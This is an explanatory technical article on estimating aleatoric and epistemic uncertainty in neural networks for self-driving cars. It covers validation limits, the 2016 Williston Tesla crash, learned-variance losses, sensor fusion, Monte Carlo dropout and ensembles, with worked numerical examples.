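# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Validating Deep Learning for Driving

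## What it takes to validate a neural network that drives

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning is a set of methods for giving each output of a neural network a number that indicates how far to trust it. A neural network is a program trained by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until its outputs match a collection of examples. Carmakers use these networks mainly to recognise what is on the road. Researchers divide the uncertainty of an output into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input or the scene, such as a person half hidden by rain on the lens, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, such as what an overturned truck looks like when no training image contained one, and suitable further data can reduce it. Most proposals for using uncertainty to direct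 testing and retraining rely on the epistemic kind. How much it could contribute depends on what testing a driving network involves.

### From sensors to steering

A self-driving system is usually a pipeline with three stages, and *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) uses this arrangement as its reference. Perception turns camera, radar or laser signals into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs, which pixels belong to a vehicle and where the car itself is. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning converts that forecast into steering, throttle and brake commands.

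Errors in one stage of a driving pipeline can affect the stages after it. McAllister and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a car approaches an intersection and an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception stage detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction stage receives no sign of a turn, and the planner keeps the car going straight. Passing on probabilities instead would let the planner slow down in case the other car turns.

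In the end-to-end alternative, developers train the whole path from sensors to controls jointly. McAllister and colleagues note that this can perform better because every part adapts to the others, but that separately built modules are easier to validate and to test one at a time. A tester can check whether a pipeline's perception module found the cyclist, whereas an end-to-end network may output only a steering angle. As a compromise, McAllister and colleagues propose training end to end while also requiring readable intermediate outputs, such as depth and a labelling of the scene.

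Neither design can be checked against a specification the way ordinary software can. The specification of a brake controller might require pressure to build within a set number of milliseconds of a signal, and a reviewer can check the code line by line against that requirement. Nobody can write a comparable rule that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, so engineers train a network on labelled examples instead. The resulting weights do not correspond to individual requirements, so inspecting them tells a reviewer almost nothing about whether the network will classify a child in a dinosaur costume as a pedestrian. The examples in effect serve as the specification, and they cover only the cases somebody thought to collect.

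Other car parts are easier to validate than a neural network that drives. Kalra and Paddock mention the curtain airbag in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. The airbag's maker can measure inflation time on a bench across a range of temperatures, because engineers can define and recreate its operating conditions. They can't do this for a driving network because public roads are too varied.

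### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine learning and safety engineering use the word "validation" differently. In machine learning, practitioners hold back part of their labelled data as a validation set and use it to tune the model, for example to decide how long to train or which of several versions to keep. In safety engineering, validation means gathering evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its intended use.

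High accuracy on a held-out set can be very weak evidence that a network is safe. Suppose a network detects 99% of the pedestrians in held-out images. If those images came from the same cars and cities as the training images, the figure is little guide to how well the network would detect pedestrians in a town where nobody has recorded data. It also counts a pedestrian missed at 200 metres the same as one missed at five metres, and it doesn't measure how the planner and brakes perform.

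The technical name for "intended use" is the operational design domain. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) defines it as the conditions in which an automated system is meant to operate, including road type, location, weather, speed range and lighting. For example, a manufacturer might specify motorways with clear lane markings, in dry weather, below a set speed.

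Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a network trained on Californian summers is used on Michigan roads with snow over the lane lines. The operational design domain and the training data need not cover the same situations. A mattress lying on a sunny motorway is inside the domain but may be unlike anything in the training set. Software can check the road type against a map and the weather against a rain sensor, but it has no similarly simple way to check whether a scene resembles the training data.

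### Reading a network's probabilities

For each input, a classifier produces a predictive distribution, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. For a shape at the kerb, these might be 0.7 for pedestrian, 0.2 for cyclist and 0.1 for post.

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers, and measured in bits. The kerbside shape gives about 1.16 bits. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give about 0.16 bits, and an even split over the three answers gives the maximum of 1.58. For numerical outputs the usual measure is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If a network estimates that the car ahead is 40 metres away with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the variance is 4 square metres. If fog widens the standard deviation to 10 metres, the variance rises to 100. *What Uncertainties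 Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) uses entropy to summarise uncertainty about a pixel's class and variance for uncertainty about its depth.

Neither number is much use unless the probabilities behind it are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving perception, gives the standard example that 80% of the objects a network labels as cars with 80% confidence should be cars. Checking this takes labels and many outputs, since a single output is either right or wrong. A network can be well calibrated over a year of ordinary driving and still make a terrible error, such as assigning 99% probability to "clear road" in front of a strange trailer, because a few such frames among millions barely change the average.

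### Why nobody can simply drive the miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated how long it would take to establish that a car is safe in the obvious way, by driving it and counting the deaths.

Their benchmark is the American death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treat that as a probability of failure per mile, F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so that the probability of getting through a mile without a death is R = 1 − F. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would complete n miles without a death with probability Rⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than the benchmark, the tester needs a clean record so long that a car at the benchmark rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

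n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to put an upper bound on the death rate, provided no deaths occurred. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars.

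The benchmark has changed little since. Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026) reports a federal estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. Because the required test distance grows as the human death rate falls, the lower rate raises the requirement to about 294 million miles.

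The calculation also assumes that the system does not change. Strictly, each software update restarts the count unless the developer can argue that the old miles still apply. Large commercial fleets can accumulate miles far faster than a hundred test cars, but only after release, when the public is already exposed. They therefore do not contradict Kalra and Paddock, who call it impossible to demonstrate safety by mileage before release.

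Test mileage can provide enough evidence about more common events. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about 4 million injury-free miles or 1.6 million crash-free miles would suffice for 95% confidence. But a car that rarely has minor crashes in town may still have a fatal weakness at motorway speed. Even a long clean record only shows how often failures occur, not which scene will cause the first death.

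### The crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a highway near Williston, Florida, at 74 miles per hour, with its Autopilot system controlling speed and steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car did not brake. It passed under the trailer, losing its roof, and the driver died.

Early papers on uncertainty in driving used this crash as their motivating case. Kendall and Gal open with it, saying that the perception system confused the white side of the trailer with bright sky, and that assigning high uncertainty to that output would likely have prevented the disaster. McAllister and colleagues add that the misclassification propagated to motion planning, and cite the federal highway safety agency, NHTSA. The bright-sky explanation goes back at least to Tesla's statement of June 2016, quoted in The Next Web's *Deadly crash leads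 to NHTSA investigation of Tesla Autopilot system* (2016). Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a ...", which is slightly different from saying that the system classified the trailer as sky.

The official explanation has more to do with design. When NHTSA (2017) closed its defect investigation, it found that braking for crossing traffic was outside the system's expected capabilities. Automatic braking required the camera and radar to agree. The camera's classifier relied on a large dataset of vehicle rear ends, in which the side of a trailer "would not be a 'true' target". The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. On a test track, neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing dummy vehicle, and none of the manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed their systems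 to do so. Mobileye, which supplied the camera's chip, had given much the same explanation in a statement printed by Electrek.

NTSB reached a compatible conclusion, that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It could not determine what the camera had registered, because the images investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. A witness told them that sun glare was not a problem. The system may still have confused the truck with the sky, but this is conjecture, and the investigators explained the car's failure to brake without it.

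The two versions illustrate different kinds of uncertainty, so it matters which is right. White paint lost against a bright sky is an ambiguous input, which is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and McAllister and colleagues give an over-exposed image as an example of this kind. A dataset without the sides of trailers leaves a gap in what the classifier learned, which is a source of epistemic uncertainty, so the official version seems to make the stronger case for epistemic estimates. But NHTSA's wording leaves open whether the dataset lacked such images or contained them marked as things to ignore. A network trained to ignore trailer sides could have rejected this one with low uncertainty of either kind.

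A high uncertainty would not have applied the brakes by itself either. According to NTSB, the cruise control could already brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify, provided the radar also detected it, and the car's data showed no such detection. NHTSA says the makers of these systems designed the classification to avoid false braking. In a system built that way, uncertainty about an object counts against braking unless an engineer has specified another response. Kendall and Gal's "likely" is a guess, because nobody built the system they describe or has the images it would have processed.

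A much simpler safeguard might have prevented the crash near Williston. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, to highways with entry and exit ramps, where trucks do not turn across traffic. The road near Williston was not one of these, but the software still let the driver switch Autopilot on. A car can check the road type against a map, without a neural network. NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot struck a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

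### A warning that needs neither a label nor a crash

Scoring a network on an image requires somebody to label the image, and learning from mileage requires crashes. Uncertainty estimates remain attractive because they require only the input and the network (or several copies of it), so a developer can compute them for frames that no person will look at.

*The Road to Safety* describes how developers could use estimates of each kind of uncertainty. On the road, high aleatoric uncertainty from fog or a blocked sensor could make the car slow down or stop somewhere safe. High epistemic uncertainty could flag an object of a type missing from the training data. Developers could also use epistemic uncertainty to choose which recordings to label and add to the training set.

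The hope is roughly that, some months before the Williston crash, another car on the same software would have passed a trailer standing broadside in a lay-by, registered high epistemic uncertainty and uploaded the frame. An annotator would have labeled it, and engineers would have found similar frames and retrained the network before any car met such a trailer at 74 miles per hour. This works only if the uncertainty is high for that first trailer. But the same review reports that networks make confidently incorrect predictions on inputs sufficiently different from their training data, and a car that uploads only uncertain frames would never upload those.

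## Aleatoric uncertainty: noise and ambiguity in the scene

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the true answer given the input. For example, many different scenes could have produced the same foggy image of a trailer, some with the trailer at 55 metres and others with it at 65. More pictures of trailers can teach a network what a trailer looks like, but they can't determine how far away the one in this image is. The name comes from *alea*, the Latin word for a game of dice.

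For a numerical answer y and an input x, this spread is the conditional variance,

Var(y | x) = E[(y − E[y | x])² | x],

where E stands for an average over all the scenes that fit the input. The best possible predictor would output E[y | x], and its average squared error would still equal Var(y | x). For a choice between classes, the counterpart is the entropy of the true class probabilities given the input. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a real road because, as *The Road to Safety* points out, the best possible predictor is unknown and a dataset supplies only one true answer per input. A network can only estimate the spread.

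### Constant noise and varying noise

Noise is homoscedastic if its spread is the same for every input, and heteroscedastic if the spread depends on the input. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would have homoscedastic noise if its readings scattered by 3 centimetres at every range. Distance estimates from a camera have heteroscedastic noise. Kendall and Gal give the example that a network should estimate depth confidently from a richly textured image with strong converging lines, but not from an image of a blank wall.

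A single noise figure can be badly misleading, although an engineer can easily calculate one from the average squared error on held-out data. Suppose a detector's typical error is 1 metre for nearby cars and 7 metres for distant ones. A single figure fitted to equal numbers of both would be 5 metres (the square root of the average of 1 and 49). A planner using it would be far too cautious about nearby cars and not cautious enough about distant ones.

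### Where the noise comes from

Part of a lidar's noise comes from timing. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and the pulse goes out and back, so a one-nanosecond timing error changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. In rain or fog, droplets scatter part of the pulse, which weakens the return from the real object and can add false returns from the air in front of it. *The Road to Safety* also lists snow, interference and a blocked sensor. In a camera, movement during the exposure blurs edges. A car crossing at 15 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure.

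Distance magnifies small measurement errors. A stereo camera estimates depth from disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the left and right images. The standard formula is Z = fB/d, where Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two lenses and d the disparity. *Not Just Seeing, Understanding What's Uncertain* (van Loon) applies it to driving scenes. If f is 2,000 pixels and B is 0.5 metres, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels, and misreading it by one pixel changes the estimated depth by about 0.4 metres. At 80 metres the disparity is 12.5 pixels, and the same misreading changes the estimate by 6 or 7 metres. Lidar has a similar problem because its beams fan out. Beams 0.2 degrees apart land 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 35 centimetres at 100 metres, so a distant car returns only a few points.

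Occlusion removes information about the hidden part of an object. If a parked van hides all but the front corner of a car, the sensor data fit a short hatchback and a long estate equally well.

The labels also contain noise. One annotator may call a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian and another may say cyclist, and two annotators rarely trace the edge of a car through the same pixels. Kendall and Gal found that their road-scene network estimated more aleatoric uncertainty along object boundaries and for distant objects. Recorded human driving can be ambiguous too. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving network that receives only the next target point on its route. Its planned paths spread sideways where they extend past that point, because the input doesn't determine which way the car should go afterwards.

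The same network's planned speed was most uncertain around traffic signals and other road users, which the paper interprets as at least partly aleatoric. A driver waiting at a junction may not have decided whether to pull out, and more training data would not reveal what that driver will do. A single bell curve describes such a situation badly because, if a car may turn left or right, the average of the two paths runs straight ahead, where the car will not go. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) therefore represents the other driver's intent as a discrete random variable, with a probability for each option. It also has the automated car act in ways that help reveal that intent. The extra observations can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which extra training data cannot do, just as adding a radar can reduce the uncertainty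 that fog causes in camera images.

### Learning a noise level from errors

A network can learn to estimate how noisy an image is, even though annotators cannot label the noise as they can label the distance to a car. *The Road to Safety* credits this method to Nix and Weigend, who published it in 1994. Kendall and Gal later combined it with estimates of epistemic uncertainty in deep networks.

The network outputs two numbers for each object, a distance and a spread s. Let r be the error, the labelled distance minus the predicted one. If errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation s, the probability density of an error r is exp(−r²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)). Training should make the labelled answers as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of this density. Without its constant term, that gives the loss

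L = r²/(2s²) + ½ log s².

To find the s that minimises the loss for a given error, set the derivative to zero:

dL/ds = −r²/s³ + 1/s = 0, so s² = r² and s = |r|.

The derivative is negative for smaller values of s and positive for larger ones, so this is a minimum. For an error of 2 metres, using natural logarithms:

| Predicted spread s | r²/(2s²) | ½ log s² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
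| 2 m | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 4 m | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

The first term penalizes a predicted spread that is too small, and the second penalizes one that is too large. Without the second term, the network could reduce its loss to almost nothing by predicting an enormous spread for everything.

The network has no access to the error r when it processes a new image. It is trained on many similar images with different errors and must assign them similar spreads. The best shared value of s² is the average of r². If distant cars in fog produce errors of −3, −1, 1 and 3 metres, the average square is 5 and the best spread is about 2.2 metres. The network can then output about 2.2 metres for the next distant car in fog. Kendall and Gal have the network output log s² instead of s, which avoids dividing by zero. In their experiments, they also replaced the squared error with the absolute error because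 that usually works better on images.

### Why noisy examples count for less

Training corrects the predicted distance in proportion to the slope of the loss, whose size is |r|/s². A 2-metre error produces a correction of size 2 when s = 1, but only 0.125, a sixteenth as large, when s = 4. Once the network has learned that a kind of image is noisy, errors on those images change its weights much less. Wrong labels therefore do less damage, provided the network can tell from the input which images are likely to have them.

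Kendall and Gal attribute a modest improvement in accuracy to this effect. On CamVid, a set of road scenes, the average overlap between predicted and labelled regions rose from 67.1% to 67.4%. On Make3D, a depth dataset, the average relative error fell from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root mean square error stayed almost the same.

The weighting can also make the network learn less from rare types of vehicle. Before the network has learned such a type, it makes large errors on it, just as it does in fog, so the learned variance can include epistemic uncertainty as well as noise.

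### Noise in classification

An ordinary classifier already gives some indication of noise, since it can spread probability across several classes when an image is ambiguous. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Kendall and Gal have the network also predict a noise level for each score. They add random noise of that size to the scores many times, convert each noisy set into probabilities and average the results. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability for the labelled class.

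Suppose the scores are 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist". Softmax gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.88. If each score has a spread of 2, the averaged probability drops to about 0.73. This spread raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.32 if the label is "pedestrian", but lowers it from 2.13 to 1.29 if the label is "cyclist". The network therefore reduces its loss by predicting a large spread on images where its scores are often wrong and a small one elsewhere. The sampling adds little computation because the network processes the image only once and new noise is drawn only for the scores.

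### An early test with lidar

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, applied the learned-variance loss to a network that finds vehicles in lidar data. They trained it on 9,918 frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and tested it on 2,010 others. For each vehicle, the network output the 24 coordinates of a three-dimensional box's eight corners, with a variance for each coordinate. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network 40 times on each candidate box, switching off random units each time (Monte Carlo dropout), and measured how much the outputs varied.

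The aleatoric variance rose with distance (correlation 0.537), whereas the epistemic variance had almost no correlation with it (−0.029). In the scenes Feng and colleagues illustrate, the aleatoric variance was also larger for the hidden corners of a vehicle than for the corners facing the lidar. The epistemic estimates were lower for boxes that overlapped the true vehicle more closely. They were often high for vans and trucks, which were rare in the training set, and for "ghost" detections where no vehicle existed.

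The aleatoric variance, by contrast, was hardly related to how well the boxes overlapped the true vehicles. This is odd because the loss ties the predicted variance to the size of the error. In a bachelor's thesis on stereo depth, van Loon found fairly strong correlations of 0.59 to 0.64 between learned noise and depth error on real driving images. The results may differ partly because overlap depends on a box's size and heading as well as its position, whereas van Loon compared distances directly.

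Adding the noise estimate made the detector slightly more accurate. Feng and colleagues report a relative improvement of 1% to 5% in the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of vehicles found. The largest gain was from 0.508 to 0.533. The version with only the epistemic estimate did slightly worse than the plain detector. The version with both estimates did better than the plain detector at most overlap thresholds, but worse than the version with only the noise estimate.

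### Newer detectors and predictors

Current research detectors output variances in much the same way. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on images from six cameras and another on lidar, using the nuScenes driving dataset, which has ten object classes. Each detector outputs variances for an object's position and size, learned with the same loss, and a similar number for its heading.

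Beemelmanns and colleagues then checked whether the variances were calibrated. If they were, half of the true positions would fall inside the predicted 50% intervals, 90% inside the 90% intervals, and so on. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated and observed percentages for position. The corrupted data simulate problems such as bad weather and sensor faults.

| How the spread is obtained | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
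|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Formula using only distance, fitted for each class | 2.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Learned variance, rescaled for each class | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| The same, also adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

A simple formula based on distance did better than the raw learned variance on normal camera data and about as well on normal lidar data. Much of the noise in position evidently depends on the object's distance and type. The formula did much worse on corrupted data because it gives a car at 30 metres the same variance in any weather. The learned variance responds to the image itself, although it also needed rescaling to become well calibrated.

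The scores cover only the objects that the detector found. A pedestrian whom it missed has no box and no variance at all.

Van Loon tested whether learned noise behaves as the definition of aleatoric uncertainty requires. The noise estimates barely changed when the training set grew from about 16,500 image pairs to 165,000, and they rose with true depth (correlations of 0.66 to 0.72). But when van Loon applied the networks to synthetic driving scenes from a different dataset, the correlation between learned noise and error dropped to between 0.05 and 0.17. A network learns from its training data how noisy different inputs are, and what it learns may not carry over to another dataset.

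The same approach works for forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a network that outputs a mean and a variance for another vehicle's future acceleration and rate of turn. The method draws many samples from these distributions, passes each through equations of motion and measures how far the resulting positions scatter. The scatter grows quickly with time. A constant acceleration error of 0.5 metres per second squared produces a position error of 0.25 metres after one second and 2.25 metres after three.

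### What the vehicle uses the estimate for

The standard way to combine sensor measurements according to their reliability is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance. Suppose a camera places another car at 40 metres with a spread of 4 metres, and lidar places it at 42 metres with a spread of 0.5 metres. The weights are 1/16 and 4, so the combined estimate is 41.97 metres. If the camera's network wrongly gave a spread of 0.5 metres, the estimate would move to 41 metres and its calculated spread would shrink to 0.35 metres. An overconfident sensor therefore makes the combined estimate less reliable but reduces its calculated uncertainty.

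The measurements can also come from a single sensor. *Difficulty-Aware Label-Guided Denoising for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) summarises MonoFlex, a 2021 detector that computes an object's depth in several ways from one camera image and combines the results according to their predicted noise.

A tracker uses the variance to set how far each new detection moves an object's estimated position. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting an object's position and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. In one dimension, the filter moves the prediction towards the measurement by a fraction P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a cyclist at 50 metres with P = 1, and the detector reports 53. With R = 1, the new estimate is 51.5 metres. With R = 9, it is 50.3, because the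 filter treats most of the difference as noise.

Trackers often use a fixed R. *CANMOT* (2026) criticises giving all object classes similar noise, because measurements show that noise differs between classes. *Easy-Poly* (2025) adjusts R for an object's range and partial visibility. *CalibTrack* (2026) trains a network to predict the noise of each detection when several cameras track pedestrians. It does this at the detector because the tracker needs the variance before filtering begins, to decide whether detections from two cameras belong to the same person. A gap of 3 metres between the detections is strong evidence against a match if the expected difference is 1 metre, but little evidence if the expected difference is 3 metres.

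Planners can turn the variance into a safety margin. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarge each obstacle by a distance chosen so that the position errors along both horizontal axes stay within it with a set probability. For independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres on each axis and a probability of 95%, the margin is 1.12 metres. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the margin to 2.24 metres, which may leave no room to pass a parked car on a narrow street. Setting the probability for the whole planned path would be closer to what safety requires, but Chen and colleagues consider that too slow to compute while driving.

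They also argue that the size of an uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate its importance. A blurred object far from the planned path may not affect how the car should drive, while a small error about an object beside the lane may force a detour. Their system samples several possible obstacle positions and computes how much each would change the cost of the best path. If the expected reduction in cost is large enough, the car queries a larger AI model on a remote server. In the CARLA driving simulator, this halved unnecessary queries compared with querying at fixed intervals and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%. That comparison tests when the car should query the larger model and does not isolate how much the safety margins contributed.

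## Epistemic uncertainty: what the network has not learned

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data about equally well. If two engineers train the same network on the same images but start from different random weights, they get two different networks with similar scores. Both recognise upright trucks, because training corrected any weights that failed to. If the images included no overturned truck, training did not make the networks agree on one, and the first may output "truck" where the second outputs "building". Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, "knowledge") about an input is the spread of outputs over all the networks that fit the training data about equally well. A wide spread means that the training data do not determine the answer for that input.

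Bayes' rule makes "about equally well" precise. It gives every possible set of weights W a probability in the light of the training data D:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D).

Here p(W) is the prior, a distribution over weights that the engineer chooses before training, such as a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | W) is the probability that a network with weights W assigns to the labels in the training set. The result, p(W | D), is the posterior. If two sets of weights have the same prior probability and one makes the training labels twice as probable, its posterior probability is also twice as high. The prediction for a new input x averages the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

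p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because it requires p(D), the likelihood averaged over every set of weights that the prior allows. With two weights, an engineer could try 100 values of each and run 10,000 networks on the training set. The object detector used in *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) has about 43 million weights, and the number of networks needed to try only two values of each would have about 13 million digits. No formula gives the average directly either, because the outputs depend on the weights in too complicated a way.

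One shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists among the standard methods. It replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on a trained network's weights. The curve is wide in directions where the weights could change a lot without worsening the fit, and narrow where small changes would worsen it. The network doesn't need retraining, but the widths come from the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the loss for each weight changes with every other weight. For 43 million weights the table has nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, so developers have to approximate the Hessian as well.

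### Splitting the total

Suppose an engineer has a handful of networks drawn from the posterior, or from a stand-in for it. Each one produces a predictive distribution for the same input, and averaging these gives the overall prediction. The entropy of that average is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual networks + mutual information.

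The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because it measures the uncertainty that remains when each network is taken on its own. The mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about the answer from learning the right weights, and it is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. Researchers who use it to pick training data call it the BALD score.

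Suppose several networks classify two inputs as either "pedestrian" or "not a pedestrian". The first is a shape in fog, and every network gives it a 50% probability of being a pedestrian. The second is an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a mobility scooter with a rain canopy. Half the networks assign 99% to "pedestrian" and half assign 1%. Each network's prediction for the second input has an entropy of −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits.

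| Input | Average prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in fog | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar vehicle | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

A planner that receives only the average prediction cannot distinguish the two cases, which need different remedies. Another thousand labelled images of foggy shapes would leave the first prediction at 50%, so the car has to slow down, get closer or use another sensor. In the second case, a few hundred labelled images of canopied scooters would probably rule out half the networks.

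For numerical outputs, the split uses variance:

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means.

If four networks place a trailer at 38, 40, 40 and 42 metres, each with a predicted variance of 4 square metres, the four predicted distances have a variance of 2 and the total variance is 6. If they place it at 20, 40, 40 and 60 metres, the predicted distances have a variance of 200 and the total variance is 204, although each network still predicts the same noise.

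Kendall and Gal tested whether epistemic variance shrinks as the training set grows. When they trained on a quarter of the Make3D depth images, the average epistemic variance was 7.73. It fell to 4.38 with half of the images and 2.78 with all of them, while the aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. They also ran their road-scene classifier on photographs of rooms. Its epistemic score was several times higher on rooms than on roads, as expected, but training on more road images did not lower the score for rooms. That score rose slightly, from 10.9 with a quarter of the road images to 11.8 with all of them (in thousandths).

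Papers do not always use the same formulas. *Hyper-V2X* (2026), on vehicles that pool their sensor data, computes epistemic uncertainty as the variance of each class probability across sampled networks. It labels the entropy of the averaged prediction "aleatoric", but this is the total uncertainty in the decomposition above. For the scooter, that formula would give 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty instead of 0.08. Manchingal (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that Bayesian methods and ensembles are hard to compare because Bayesian methods tend to use mutual information while ensembles tend to use variance. For the scooter, the mutual information is 0.92 and the variance of the probability is 0.24, so an epistemic score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

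### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout as usual.
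2. Run it on the new image with a random selection of units at zero, and record the output.
3. Repeat this T times, with a fresh selection each time.
4. Average the outputs to get the prediction, and put the individual outputs into one of the decompositions.

Each selection of units is a slightly different network. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout makes the distribution over these networks approximate the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model. The method is practical because developers can apply it to an existing network that already uses dropout. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis on running such networks on small devices, calls the approximation coarse and notes that the estimates are sensitive to the dropout rate.

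Too few passes can miss a disagreement. Suppose 5% of the possible selections produce something other than "clear road". The probability that ten passes all return "clear road" is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 50 passes, it drops to about 8%. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found diminishing returns beyond 20 to 30 passes, but its images showed blood vessels, and a rare road object might need more.

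Gal and Ghahramani expected the dropout passes to run in parallel and take no longer than a single pass. Two years later, Kendall and Gal's network processed a 640 × 480 image in 150 milliseconds, but running 50 dropout passes often made it 50 times slower because the graphics processor lacked the memory to run them together. In the 7.5 seconds this took per image, the Tesla near Williston would have travelled about 250 metres. To reduce this delay, Kendall and Gal suggested using dropout in only the last few layers, so that the rest of the network needs to run just once.

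### Ensembles

An ensemble follows the definition of epistemic uncertainty more literally. The developer trains several networks separately, runs them all on each image and measures how much their outputs differ. *The Road to Safety* credits Lakshminarayanan and colleagues with first using ensembles this way in deep learning. They trained every member on the whole dataset and varied only the random starting weights, because training members on different subsets made performance worse. Their disagreement score is the sum of each member's divergence from the average distribution. Dividing it by the number of members gives the mutual information.

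Ensembles usually do better than dropout, possibly because their members can end up with very different weights, whereas dropout samples variations on one trained network. *The Road to Safety* reports a comparison by Gustafsson and colleagues on driving images, in which ensembles were better calibrated than dropout and better at ranking predictions from most to least accurate. However, a plain ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, memory and computation of a single network.

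Yang and colleagues, a team from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, tried to avoid most of this overhead. Their detector has an encoder, which turns the camera image into features, and a decoder, which compares the features with a list of learned queries, each of which can return one object. Their training method produces five separately initialised groups of queries. Developers normally discard four of these groups, but Yang and colleagues keep all five. Each group returns a full set of detections in the same pass, and the software then matches overlapping boxes and computes the variance of their coordinates.

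The table gives their results on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The quality score is higher when a detector's boxes are more accurate and its uncertainty about class and position is more realistic.

| Method | Decoder time | Weights (millions) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.7 ms | 43.2 | 9.4 |
| Dropout, five passes in parallel | 18.4 ms | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 53.4 ms | 89.3 | 19.3 |
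| Five query groups | 18.4 ms | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| Five query groups with dropout | 18.4 ms | 43.5 | 21.4 |

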